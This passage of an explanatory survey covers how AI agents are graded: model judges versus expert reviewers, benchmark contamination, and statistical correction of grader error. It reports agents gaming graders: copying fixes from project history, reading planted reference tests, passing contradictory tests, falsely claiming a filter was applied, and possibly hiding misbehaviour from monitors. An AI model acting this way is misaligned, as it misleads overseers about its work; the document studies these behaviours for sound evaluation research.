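A model judge could in principle notice the deleted lunch, forgive the full sentence about Acadia and reject the silent airline agent. What it notices depends on what it gets to see. Trajectories can run to hundreds of steps, each with a screenshot or a long page of text, and many judges can't take in all of that at once. Researchers have handled this in several ways:

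- An early judge for web agents received the agent's stated reasoning, its actions and only the final page, either as a screenshot or as a written description.
- Another had a language model summarise how each page differed from the one before, and read only the summaries.
- Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *What is Your Agent's GPA?*, removed messages that the record repeated at every step. This loses very little.
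- Chong, Abichandani and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose*, give the judge the log of messages and tool calls, with no access to the environment itself.
- Ning, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *iPrefBench*, a benchmark of phone assistants, include every action and screenshot, plus private facts about the simulated user.

Any shortening of the record of an agent's steps limits which errors the judge can find. If the judge sees only the final page, a mistaken purchase ten steps earlier may appear only in the agent's own account of what it did. A judge that has the log but no access to the environment also can't check whether a tool that reported success really worked.

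Judges also differ in what they score. Some give one verdict on the outcome. Chong and colleagues split each task into short written subgoals, such as "Agent should enable Wifi", and ask the judge about each one separately. They run it several times, take the majority vote, and score the agent by the share of subgoals it achieved. Jia and colleagues use separate judges for different aspects of the work, including the quality of the plan, the use of tools and wasted effort.

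### Rules and judges against six experts

AgentRewardBench compares both kinds of grader with people. Lù and colleagues collected 1,302 trajectories from agents built on four models, working on 351 tasks from five web benchmarks. Six experts who research web agents reviewed the screenshots, actions and reasoning, and could open the environment when the screenshots weren't enough. For each trajectory, they recorded whether the agent had achieved the goal, taken unnecessary actions that could cause side effects, or got stuck repeating actions.

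Across all five benchmarks, experts agreed with 83.8% of the passes that the official rule-based checks gave, but the checks found only 55.9% of the successes. The best model judge, based on GPT-4o, found 83.1% of the successes, but experts agreed with only 69.8% of its passes.

The reported percentages are detailed enough to reconstruct the counts for WebArena. On its 310 test attempts, the experts counted 119 successes.

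| WebArena, 310 attempts | Rule-based checks | GPT-4o judge |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 81 | 151 |
| Passed, and experts agreed | 64 | 106 |
| Wrongly passed | 17 | 45 |
| Wrongly failed | 55 | 13 |
| Cohen's kappa with the experts | 0.48 | 0.62 |

Experts put the true success rate at 38%, while the rules gave 26% and the judge 49%. The low score from the rules only appears to contradict the checklist paper, which found WebArena's scores slightly too high. The rules do pass some bad work (17 attempts, about 5% of the total), but they fail three times as much good work, so they scored these agents well below the experts' figure.

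The expert labels are themselves somewhat noisy. A second expert labelled the GPT-4o agent's WebArena trajectories, and the two experts agreed on 89.3% of them. With success rates near 42%, that gives a kappa of roughly 0.78, so both graders agreed with the first expert much less than the second expert did.

On WebArena, the rules and the judge both ranked the two agents in the wrong order. The experts gave the GPT-4o agent 33 successes out of 78 and the agent based on Qwen2.5-VL, an open model from Alibaba, 26. Qwen led by 23 to 20 under the rules and by 41 to 39 under the judge. A leaderboard based on either grader would have ranked Qwen first, although margins this small could be partly due to chance.

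The judge's mistakes show how reading a record differs from checking a result. One user asked an agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. The agent found the right cereal, put it in the cart and stopped, but the judge wrote that the agent had purchased it. A program that checked the shop's database for an order would not have made this mistake. In another case, an agent repeatedly failed to apply a filter but wrote in its reasoning that it had succeeded, and the judge accepted this as true.

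An experiment suggests that GPT-4o mini, a smaller judge, relied heavily on such claims. Experts agreed with 64.5% of its passes when it was given a screenshot of the final page, and with 60.7% when it had no view of that page. Adding a text version of the page to the screenshot did not improve the result.

Only 6.5 to 7.2% of this judge's warnings about side effects were correct, depending on its input, so a person who followed them up would find about 13 to 14 false alarms for every real problem. Final-state checks often miss side effects because they don't test for them, whereas this judge did check for them but couldn't reliably identify which actions mattered.

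All the agents and judges in AgentRewardBench date from early 2025 or before. Current judges are much stronger, so the benchmark's exact figures no longer describe them. The tendency to accept an agent's own account is still worth testing for, because a persuasive agent could exploit it.

### Agreement at the level of steps, subgoals and tasks

*OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer judges in much finer detail. A final-state check gives zero both to an agent that fails at the start of a long task and to one that fails just before the end. OSWorld-Pro therefore divides each of its 305 desktop tasks into an average of about nine subgoals, which the agent has to complete in order.

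A team of 25 annotators and reviewers labelled every step of the trajectories, producing 67,264 labels. All the annotators had at least a bachelor's degree and six months' experience of this kind of work, and one task took them between 5 and 20 hours. For each step they answered four questions:

1. Which subgoal was the agent working on?
2. Was that subgoal feasible?
3. Did the step make progress?
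4. Did it complete the subgoal?

A reviewer labelled each task before seeing the annotator's answers, so the researchers could measure how well the two people agreed. They then gave a model judge the same questions, with the whole trajectory in a single request. A request with hundreds of screenshots could reach 500 megabytes, and only OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models accepted requests that large.

The table shows the results for the strongest of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, at its highest reasoning effort. The scores for steps are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "yes" and "no" answers, so a rare answer counts as much as a common one.

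| Level | What the score measures | Second human | Model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step | Which subgoal | 98.4 | 97.0 |
| Step | Feasible | 91.6 | 61.9 |
| Step | Progress | 94.1 | 74.7 |
| Step | Completed | 97.6 | 94.3 |
| Subgoal | Share with the right final status | 95.6 | 94.1 |
| Task | 100 minus the average error in the share of subgoals completed | 96.0 | 93.0 |

The judge was nearly as good as a second person at following what the agent was doing and noticing when it finished something, but it did badly on feasibility. Humans labelled 15.3% of the cases as infeasible and the judge only 5.1%, so it missed at least two thirds of them. More reasoning made this worse, as the same model labelled 9.7% infeasible with reasoning switched off.

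Wang and colleagues suspect that feasibility and progress are more subjective. A menu option may seem not to exist until someone opens the right submenu, and people could reasonably disagree about whether a step that adds both a feature and a bug counts as progress. That explains some of the difficulty, but two people still agreed, with a kappa of 0.847 on feasibility and 0.869 on progress, so the questions have fairly stable answers that the judge often missed.

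Much of this weakness disappears at the higher levels because of how the scores are calculated. A subgoal counts as completed if at least one step is labelled "completed", so the judge can pick the wrong step and still be right about the subgoal. Its answers about feasibility and progress don't affect these scores. Errors can also cancel at the task level. If an agent completes 6 of 10 subgoals, and the judge misses one of them but wrongly credits one of the other four, the reported score is still 60%.

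The judge's judgements are therefore good evidence of how far an agent got, but much weaker evidence of whether a particular step was useful. A researcher who wanted to reward an agent for each good step during training would need reliable judgements of individual steps. The judge does have the advantage of being cheap, since judging all 305 tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol cost about $250, or roughly 80 cents each.

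Step labels show behaviour that a final-state check can't. For instance, Claude Opus 5 sometimes completed every subgoal but also took more than 50 steps that served none of them.

### Humans who use the judge's own criteria

Developers often report that their trajectory judges agree closely with people, but the meaning of that agreement depends on what the developers asked those people to do.

| | Sample | Humans | What the humans judged | Result for the judge |
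|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lù and colleagues | 310 WebArena attempts | Six web-agent researchers across the whole study | Whether the agent achieved the user's goal, with access to the environment | Kappa about 0.62, from the reported percentages |
| Wang and colleagues | 305 tasks, 2,814 subgoals | 25 trained annotators and reviewers | Each step, against the same list of subgoals as the judge | 94.1% of subgoals right |
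| Ning and colleagues | 100 trajectories | Two annotators, 50 trajectories each | Each criterion in the judge's rubric | Kappa 0.89 on criteria, 0.94 on task success |
| Jia and colleagues | 59 records with 281 marked errors | Experts who marked the errors, and three annotators who sorted them | Which of the judge's categories each error belonged to | 95.0% of the errors found |

The highest kappas come from iPrefBench, where the humans used the judge's rubric. In one of its tasks, a user says a friend paid for both their tickets to a show and asks the agent to send the friend their share. The agent has to find out who the friend was and how much to send. The judge, Claude Sonnet 5, is given the hidden answer, Theo Nguyen and $85. With that answer, checking the payment takes no expertise, and two careful readers of the same record should nearly always agree.

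Each trajectory had only one annotator, so the study can't show how well two people would have agreed. Ning and colleagues also regraded their results with Gemini 3.7 Flash, which agreed with Claude Sonnet 5 at a kappa of 0.91. This makes it less likely that the grades reflect one model's quirks, but both models used the same rubric.

The 95.0% from Jia and colleagues is the share of human-marked errors that their judges found, so it doesn't count false alarms. A single general judge found at most 54.8%, but a set of specialised judges has more chances to flag an error. Annotators had also already assigned every error to at least one of the judges' categories, so each error had a judge designed to find it. On overall verdicts, the judges agreed with people 73.1% of the time on these public records and 82.3% on a private set of 17.

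Agreement rises under these conditions for reasons mostly unrelated to the rubric's quality. A shared rubric settles in advance many of the choices on which people would otherwise differ, as it did for the engineers at Google. If it also breaks the task into small factual questions, and everyone answers them from the same record, people can disagree mainly about whether someone misread a screen.

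High agreement in such a study shows that the judge applies the rubric correctly. Whether the rubric contains what an expert would care about is a separate matter, because the annotators had no opportunity to say that a criterion was missing. Suppose a judge passes 60 of 100 trajectories, and annotators with the same rubric pass exactly the same 60. Their kappa is 1. Now an expert without the rubric reviews the work and rejects 15 of the 60 because the agent changed settings it should have left alone. The expert accepts none of the other 40. The judge agrees with this expert on 85 trajectories, and chance agreement is 0.6 × 0.45 + 0.4 × 0.55 = 49%, so

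kappa = (0.85 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49) ≈ 0.71

Every one of the 15 errors is a false positive, and the first comparison could not have revealed any of them.

The lower kappa in AgentRewardBench, where experts answered an open question about success, is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it, because the judge was an older model and the tasks were different. In a clean test, one group of experts would apply the rubric and another would say only whether they would accept the work, on the same trajectories.

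iPrefBench has an example of what a completion rubric can leave out. Ning and colleagues added a phase in which the agent asks the user about anything unclear before it starts. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate rose from 39.2% to 53.8%. But it now sent the user 1.37 questions per task on average, up from 0.24, and the share of its requests for information that were necessary fell from 60.4% to 42.5%. The researchers had anticipated this and measured the questions separately. By the completion rubric alone, the second version is simply better, although a user who has to answer almost six times as many questions might prefer the first.

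## Contamination, cheating and optimisation against the grader

Researchers measure a grader's agreement with experts on one batch of work. Developers then use the same grader to pick the best of many attempts, choose between versions of an agent, or train the next model. All of these uses favour high-scoring work, whether the score came from quality or from the grader's mistakes. The grader can therefore agree with experts much less on the resulting work than it did on the original batch.

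### Choosing by a noisy score

Suppose the quality of submissions has a variance of 1, and the grader adds an independent random error that also has a variance of 1. If both follow a normal distribution, then on average

quality above average = 1 / (1 + 1) × score above average

If quality and grader error each have a variance of 1, a submission that scores 2 points above average is, on average, only 1 point better than average, and the rest of its advantage is luck. If the grader's error variance were 0.25, the share due to real quality would rise from half to 1 / 1.25 = 80%.

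In this example, score and quality correlate at 0.71 across all submissions, which would look respectable in a validation study. Among the top tenth by score, the correlation is only 0.38, because those scores are close together while quality still varies considerably. Experts who checked only the best-scoring work would find the grader much less reliable than it appeared in the validation study.

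Random error in the scores makes selection less effective, but choosing the top scorer from more submissions still gives a better winner. If some submissions use an exploit that earns the top score regardless of quality, choosing from more submissions can give a worse winner. The table assumes that one submission in 100, at random, uses such an exploit, and that these submissions are of average quality. All figures are points above average.

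| Submissions to choose from | Winner's score, random error only | Winner's quality, random error only | Winner's quality with the exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| 500 | 4.3 | 2.1 | 0.0 |

With 500 submissions, at least one almost certainly uses the exploit, so the selection gains nothing.

Training can make reward hacking more common, because a model rewarded for an exploit will use it more often. *Countdown-Code* (2026), a study of how reward hacking arises in training, found that it increased after fine-tuning in every model tested. In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open model, reward hacks reached 41% of the solutions that passed the visible tests, on tasks unlike those used in training.

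*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that work towards a visible score on large programs. Its 30 tasks range from a parser to an operating-system kernel. Agents can see and repeatedly run tests of each separate feature, but not a hidden set that combines the same features. Most agents came close to full marks on the visible tests. Claude Code's pass rate was 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden tests than on the visible ones, and further rounds of work didn't reliably close the gaps. Keeping the attempt with the best visible score gave Codex its largest gap, but another agent did better with this method than with a more elaborate search.

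Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which goes too far. An agent can fail to make features work together without cheating, and weaker models had larger gaps, as we would expect if lack of ability were part of the cause. *Countdown-Code* warns against treating hidden-test failures alone as proof of hacking. Whatever the cause, the visible tests no longer separated good programs from bad ones.

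### Fixes in the training data

Contamination can raise a score without any exploit. SWE-bench's tasks come from public projects, and models learn from public code. In its February 2026 audit, OpenAI tested for contamination by having GPT-5 question three models about every task in SWE-bench Verified, for up to 15 turns per task. GPT-5 had the task description, the human fix and the tests, and could change its approach after each answer. One model judge rated how much task-specific detail the models revealed. For the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't given too much away.

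All three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, reproduced the human-written fix or exact details of the task description for some tasks. GPT-5.2 produced the new condition in a Django login fix from only a short hint. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a code comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of a task's description and fix from little more than the task's ID.

OpenAI published examples of recall under persistent questioning but didn't report how often it happened, and such recall doesn't show that a model relies on memory in an ordinary run. Stronger evidence comes from 31 tasks that GPT-5.2 solved even though OpenAI considered them almost impossible. In one, the tests require an `edit_only` parameter that the description doesn't explicitly ask for, and GPT-5.2's reasoning included the detail that Django added this parameter around version 4.1. If memory explained all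 31 passes, it would account for 6.2 points of the model's score, though some may have been good guesses.

A Django maintainer would probably approve the `edit_only` patch, since it matches what the project did. The grader accepts it too, and both may be right about the patch, but the score still overstates how well the model would fix an issue it had never seen. Comparing the grader with experts therefore can't reveal this problem.

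AI companies know about the risk. Ganhotra points out that when OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 and Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.7, both companies mentioned signs of memorisation in notes to their coding scores.

### Fixes found during the run

A model that hasn't memorised a fix may still find it. SWE-Bench Pro's environments contained each project's later history, including the human fix, and agents with internet access could also find it online.

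According to the version history in Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology*, the firm replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE in its index of coding agents in June 2026. The Decoder reports that the firm made the change because some models had copied solutions from project histories. After the switch, Codex with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which scored 73. Claude Code with Fable 5 took first place with 77.

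The new ranking is weak evidence of how much copying had mattered. The index averages three benchmarks, so if they had equal weights, as they do now, Codex's 11-point rise means it scored about 33 points higher on DeepSWE than on SWE-Bench Pro. Copying may have inflated other agents' old scores, but it can't explain Codex's own rise, so the new tasks evidently suited Codex better.

Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* makes a cleaner comparison because it keeps the tasks the same. Jain works with Cursor, which sells a coding agent and its own model, Composer. Cursor reran two benchmarks after removing the project history and blocking most internet access. On SWE-Bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1% to 73.0% and Composer 2.5 from 74.7% to 54.0%, while the older Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than a point. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a related benchmark, Composer 2.5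 led Opus 4.6 by 79.2% to 76.3% before the restrictions but trailed it by 71.6% to 76.1% after them. Cursor has a commercial interest in these results, but they were worst for its own model.

Opus 4.8 passed 87% of SWE-Bench Pro tasks with open access. A model used to audit those runs flagged 63% of the passes, or about 55% of all tasks, as cases where Opus 4.8 had retrieved the fix. Closing access lowered the score by only 14 points, to about 73%, so Opus 4.8 could apparently pass about three quarters of the flagged tasks without looking up the answer, although memorised fixes may have helped. Counting every flagged pass as a failure would have lowered the open-access score to about 32%, far below the score with access closed.

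The amount of copying also changes quickly between models. In work for Scale AI, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) used model judges to review 3,810 passing runs on five benchmarks (*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*). The table shows the share of passed SWE-Bench Pro tasks with a confirmed violation, usually copying from the project history.

| Anthropic model | Tasks with a violation | OpenAI model | Tasks with a violation |
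|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 24% | GPT-5.1 | 2% |
| Fable 5 | 73% | GPT-5.6 Sol | 68% |
| Fable 5.1 | 11% | GPT-6 Astra | 0% |

A task counts if any passing attempt at it involved a violation, so the share of individual runs with violations may be lower. Luo and colleagues didn't give the models equal access to history and the internet, so they don't attribute the recent fall to better behaviour. But any trend line through these models' raw scores would mix changes in ability with large changes in copying.

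Cognition's FrontierCode 1.1 allows ordinary internet use but gives zero to runs flagged for consulting sources that contain the solution, according to Epoch AI. Artificial Analysis applies a similar rule in its implementation of the next version. A run that opens the original pull request automatically scores zero, while less clear cases go to a model judge.

### How often agents exploit the grader

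Reward hacking in the narrow sense means satisfying the grader with work that doesn't do the task. Unlike a copied fix, such work would usually fail an expert's review.

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured cheating in *ImpossibleBench* by changing the tests in existing benchmarks to contradict the task descriptions. They told agents to follow the description, so an agent could pass only by breaking its instructions. GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one changed expected result, and 54% of those with two tests that contradicted each other. On shorter programming problems with one changed result, it passed only 2.9%.

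Stricter instructions cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1% on the shorter problems with contradictory tests. On the contradictory SWE-bench tasks, letting it stop and ask for human help cut the rate from 54% to 9%, though this had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. These percentages measure how agents respond to tasks they can't complete honestly, so they don't show how much reward hacking inflates scores on ordinary benchmarks, where most tasks have honest solutions.

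A successor, *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026), used 89 command-line tasks that agents could solve honestly. It placed reference solutions and tests in a folder inside each task's environment and recorded whether agents opened them.

| Model | No warning | General warning against shortcuts | Told not to read the folder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 0% |
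| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 16.3% |

The general warning is the realistic case, because a benchmark's designers can't name a weakness they haven't discovered. That warning roughly halved the rate for four models but failed for Gemini.

These rates don't carry over to other settings. Roth and colleagues also ran all of these models except Gemini on two other reward-hacking benchmarks, ImpossibleBench and EvilGenie. The models exploited the tests in 78% to 100% of ImpossibleBench's impossible tasks, but in at most 2% of EvilGenie tasks. A rate therefore describes a model in a particular environment with a particular prompt, and a low rate on one benchmark is weak evidence of a low rate on another.

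### One model, three time horizons

When a benchmark's operators detect cheating, they still have to decide how to score it. METR (2026) faced this decision in June when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the environment or using a strategy the task disallows. Using its standard harness, it detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested.

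| How METR treats a cheating run | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (its standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

The rule for scoring cheating can greatly change a model's measured success rate. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at long tasks and honestly passes three, honestly fails three, and cheats on four. Its success rate is 3/10 = 30% if cheating counts as failure, 3/6 = 50% if those runs are excluded, and 7/10 = 70% if cheating counts as success. These tasks are therefore beyond the model's 50% horizon if cheating counts as failure, but well within it if cheating counts as success.

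Counting cheating as failure measures how often the model does the task as intended with these prompts, but it may underestimate ability, because the model might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Cursor's rerun suggests that this is common for looked-up fixes. Counting cheating as success mainly measures how well the model can satisfy the grader.

Leaving out the runs in which a model cheated is neutral only if the tasks it cheats on are no harder than others of the same length. The evidence on this conflicts. Roth and colleagues found more hacking on harder tasks, while Zhong and colleagues found more on impossible versions of easier ones. In METR's case, excluding these runs also left several of the most informative long tasks with no data.

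METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It believed, based on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models. Anyone quoting one of the figures needs to state the scoring rule, because the highest is at least 24 times the lowest.

### Where experts would dispute the charge

Maintainers routinely search a project's history to find out why a line of code exists or when a bug appeared. If a later version already contains a fix, a sensible engineer would usually copy it and say where it came from. On a benchmark, copying the fix can invalidate the score because it provides almost no evidence that the agent could have written the fix itself.

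Superconductor, a vendor that found agents searching for the original pull requests, uses a compromise: it removes changes made after the task's starting point but keeps the earlier history. Jain accepts that some evaluations should allow broader access because they test how well agents use everything around a codebase.

Artificial Analysis judges whether an agent cheated by what it obtained. On Terminal-Bench, an agent may install packages and read documentation. A failed search for the solution doesn't count against it if it then works out the answer itself. An agent that finds the reference solution fails even if it rewrites the code, but one that remembers the same solution from training can pass because its trajectory shows no retrieval. An expert might reasonably find that distinction arbitrary.

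Whether a model discloses what it did also matters. In one run where Roth and colleagues gave no warning, Claude Opus 5 read the planted tests, said so in its final report, and offered to redo the task without them. The folder's description said what the files were but didn't forbid reading them. Roth and colleagues count this as a hack, but many engineers would expect a colleague to read any tests they could find.

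Luo and colleagues require more evidence to confirm a violation. The evidence must show how the agent bypassed the task, that it did so knowingly (unless the act is deceptive in itself), and that the bypass affected the grade or was meant to. If a run passes without meeting the task's requirements but this evidence is missing, they put it in a separate category. In one such case, an agent wrote all seven requested tests but put them in the wrong file.

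Two of the researchers independently labelled 39 passing runs as legitimate or not. They agreed on 34, but kappa was only 0.25, partly because one label was uncommon. The same person was stricter in every disagreement, so the two probably had different standards. The model judges matched the researchers on all 31 runs where the two researchers had chosen the same detailed label, but those were presumably the easiest cases.

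### Remedies and their costs

Private tasks make contamination less likely, but experts have to write them, which is expensive. Keeping tasks private doesn't stop an agent from finding a fix in a public project, so FrontierCode needs its scoring rule even though its tasks are secret. Secrecy also prevents outside checks. Ganhotra notes that OpenAI published scores for its internal Expert-SWE benchmark but no details of the tasks or how it vetted them. He wants every score to come with an audit trail that covers human review, unstated test requirements and checks for leaks, plus a second score on any cleaner subset.

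Tasks written after a model's training ended can't be in its training data. They may be in the next model's, so benchmark writers have to keep replacing them, and scores from before and after a replacement aren't directly comparable. Between May and November 2026, the software-engineering part of Artificial Analysis' index changed from SWE-Bench Pro to DeepSWE and then to two successive versions of FrontierCode. A rise in the index over those months could come from better agents or easier tasks.

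Closing access to history and the internet takes less work but is hard to do completely. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes such changes and warns that they may not cover everything. Luo and colleagues repaired one task to block the recorded way of finding protected material, but a copy remained elsewhere, and an agent read it in one of seven new attempts. They therefore recommend running agents again after every repair. Restrictions can also make tasks much harder. Three models had passed a robot-modelling task by finding a description online, but without internet access only one of nine new attempts passed.

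Reading trajectories can catch copying and exploits that leave a convincing final result. Artificial Analysis has a model judge read every passing Terminal-Bench run. In Zhong and colleagues' study, model monitors caught 86% to 89% of cheating runs on short programming problems, but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench tasks. The monitors sometimes accepted an agent's claim that it was preserving compatibility with older code. They were 2025 models, and newer ones may do better. If 20 of 100 passing runs involve cheating and a monitor catches 60% of those 20 with no false alarms, 8 of the 88 runs still accepted, or about 9%, would involve cheating.

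False alarms take time to check. Compagna (2026), of the security company Endor Labs, reports that an automated check flagged seven runs by GPT-5.6 Sol on the company's benchmark, and that inspection cleared all of them. Models may also learn to hide misbehaviour, so METR would be more worried about future models that showed far fewer signs of it. If developers trained models to avoid a monitor's flags, the models could learn to exploit the monitor as they would any other grader.

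A second grader that nobody used for training or selection gives a fairer estimate of the winner's quality. In the earlier example with 100 submissions and only random error, the winner scored 3.5 points above average, but its quality was only 1.8 points above. A second grader with independent errors would score it 1.8 points above average, on average. If the two graders' errors had a correlation of 0.5, the second score would still be too high, at about 2.7. Two model judges that both reward the same unnecessary input checks would have correlated errors, so a different kind of grader is a better choice for the second score.

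SpecBench's hidden tests work this way, which requires writing two test suites for every program. They stay useful only as long as nobody uses them to choose between agents. A developer who tries 100 versions of an agent and keeps the one with the best hidden-test score is also selecting for the grader's errors, and needs new tests to find out how good that version is.

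## Checking a grader against experts and correcting its scores

A few hundred expert labels are often enough to measure the error in a grader's scores, and sometimes enough to correct it. How much we can learn from the labels depends on which submissions the experts see and what they know about each one.

### A validation procedure

A team that wants to check a grader can proceed as follows:

1. State the use. Write down whether the score has to support a level, a ranking or a trend, whether the standard is functional correctness or mergeability, and how large an error would change the decision.
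2. Sample the submissions. Draw them at random from every model of interest and every range of scores, including failures. Spread them over many tasks, because patches for the same task tend to succeed or fail together.
3. Collect the labels blind. Reviewers should see neither the grader's verdict nor the model's name. Give part of the sample to two reviewers, and show each reviewer some patches again a few weeks later.
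4. Compute the error rates for each model separately, with confidence intervals.
5. Decide whether to use the raw score, correct it, or keep expert review for this purpose.

A grader's sensitivity is the share of good work (work the experts accept) that it passes, and its specificity is the share of bad work that it fails. A grader with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.70 wrongly fails 5% of good patches and wrongly passes 30% of bad ones.

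The stated use determines how accurate the result has to be. If a company only wants to know whether maintainers would accept at least 30% of an agent's patches, an estimate of 46% that could be off by 8 points is good enough. That margin of error is too large for choosing between two agents that are 3 points apart.

The repeated patches show how consistent the reviewers are. A reviewer who makes a random mistake on 10% of patches will contradict their own earlier verdict on about 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of the repeats, so the share of contradictions gives an estimate of the mistake rate.

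### Why failed submissions need labels

If experts review only the patches a grader passes, they can't estimate how many good patches it fails. Suppose a grader passes 600 of 1,000 patches, and experts accept 37 of the 50 passes they review. That suggests about 444 good patches among the passes, but the number among the 400 failures is unknown. The true share of good patches could be anywhere from 44%, if all the failures are bad, to 84%, if they are all good. The grader's sensitivity, the share of good patches it passes, could be anywhere from 53% to 100%.

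In their study of program repair at Google, Shi and colleagues took several sensible precautions, such as hiding the model judge's verdicts from raters and limiting the sample to three patches per bug. But every patch in the sample had already passed the test for its bug. The labels can therefore be used to measure the judge's errors and to identify bad patches that passed the test, but not to work out how many good patches the test rejected.

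Now suppose the experts also review 50 of the failures and accept 3.

| | Grader passes | Grader fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All patches | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Labelled patches | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Accepted by the experts | 37 | 3 | 40 |
| Estimated good patches overall | 600 × 37/50 = 444 | 400 × 3/50 = 24 | 468 |

The true rate is therefore about 47%, sensitivity is 444/468 ≈ 95%, and specificity is 376/532 ≈ 71%.

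The scaling in the last row is necessary because the sample overrepresents failures. Without it, specificity computed from the 100 labels would be 47/60 ≈ 78%, since the grader failed 47 of the 60 patches that the experts rejected.

Fifty failures is also a small sample. With three acceptances out of 50, the true share of good patches among the failures could be anywhere from about 1% to 17%, which puts sensitivity between roughly 87% and 99%. METR's estimate from failing patches was uncertain for the same reason.

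### Correcting for known error rates

If the error rates are known, simple algebra recovers the true rate from the observed one. The grader's passes consist of good work that it rightly passed and bad work that it wrongly passed:

observed = true × sensitivity + (1 − true) × (1 − specificity)

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives

observed = true × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + 1 − specificity

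and therefore

true = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With an observed pass rate of 60%, a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.70, the true rate is

(0.60 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.30 / 0.65 ≈ 46%

Counting patches confirms this. Of 1,000 patches, about 462 are good and 538 are bad. The grader passes 95% of the good ones (439) and 30% of the bad ones (161), for a total of 600 passes.

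Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model judges. The formula works equally well for hidden tests or any other grader that passes or fails each submission.

Lee and colleagues also show that a grader can score weak models too high and strong ones too low. With the error rates above, the two kinds of mistake balance at a true rate of 0.30 / 0.35 ≈ 86%, so models below that rate score too high and models above it too low. The grader also shrinks the differences between models. If two models are really 10 points apart, their scores differ by only 10 × 0.65 = 6.5 points.

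### When error rates don't carry over

Expert labels are expensive, so it is tempting to measure a grader's error rates once and reuse them for other benchmarks and models. The result can be badly wrong. Keep the observed pass rate at 60% and sensitivity at 0.95, but suppose the specificity on the new benchmark isn't 0.70:

| Actual specificity | Actual true rate |
|---|---|
| 0.60 | 36% |
| 0.70 | 46% |
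| 0.85 | 56% |

Correcting with the old specificity gives 46% in all three cases. The formula occasionally gives an impossible result, such as a true pass rate of −8% from an observed rate of 25%. Unless chance variation explains such a result, the error rates must be wrong for this benchmark.

Comparisons between models are even easier to get wrong. Suppose the grader passes 95% of good patches from both models (a sensitivity of 0.95) but catches fewer of model A's bad patches because they look more convincing than model B's.

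| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 45% | 50% |
| Specificity on this model's work | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Observed pass rate | 64.8% | 57.5% |
| Corrected with a shared specificity of 0.70 | 53% | 42% |
| Corrected with the model's own specificity | 45% | 50% |

The worse model leads by 7 points in the raw scores and by 11 after the shared correction. A shared correction can never fix a wrong ranking, because it applies the same straight-line formula to every score and so preserves their order.

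*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found this problem with real judges. Two models judged answers to MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam questions with known answers, and the paper summarised each judge's quality by *J*, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. *J* is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that passes good and bad answers equally often.

| Subject | Judge | *J* on Gemma 3's answers | *J* on Qwen 2.5's answers |
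|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Mathematics | Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 |

Both judges were much worse at judging Gemma 3's biology answers than Qwen 2.5's. The same judge could be good in one subject and poor in the other. Because the correction divides by *J*, a low *J* magnifies any mistake. When *J* is 0.09, a 1-point error in the observed score becomes an error of about 11 points in the corrected score. In the more severely affected subject, one comparison that used shared error rates confidently ranked the less accurate model higher.

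In Fiedler's simulations, the shared correction was worse than no correction when *J* was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other.

Fiedler recommends reporting *J* for each model, along with the difference and its confidence interval. An interval that includes zero doesn't prove that the error rates are equal, since a small sample gives a wide interval. The check requires expert labels for every model, so a team that runs it still does much of the labelling that shared error rates were meant to avoid. Once a team has established that the rates are stable for a judge and a set of models, it can reuse them in later evaluations of those models.

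Nobody seems to have published a similar table for maintainers' verdicts on coding agents. But METR's maintainers found different kinds of fault in different models' patches, so a grader's specificity probably varies by model.

### Prediction-powered inference

A different method avoids estimating sensitivity and specificity. In prediction-powered inference, introduced by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, the grader scores a large set of items, and a small labelled set shows how far its average is off:

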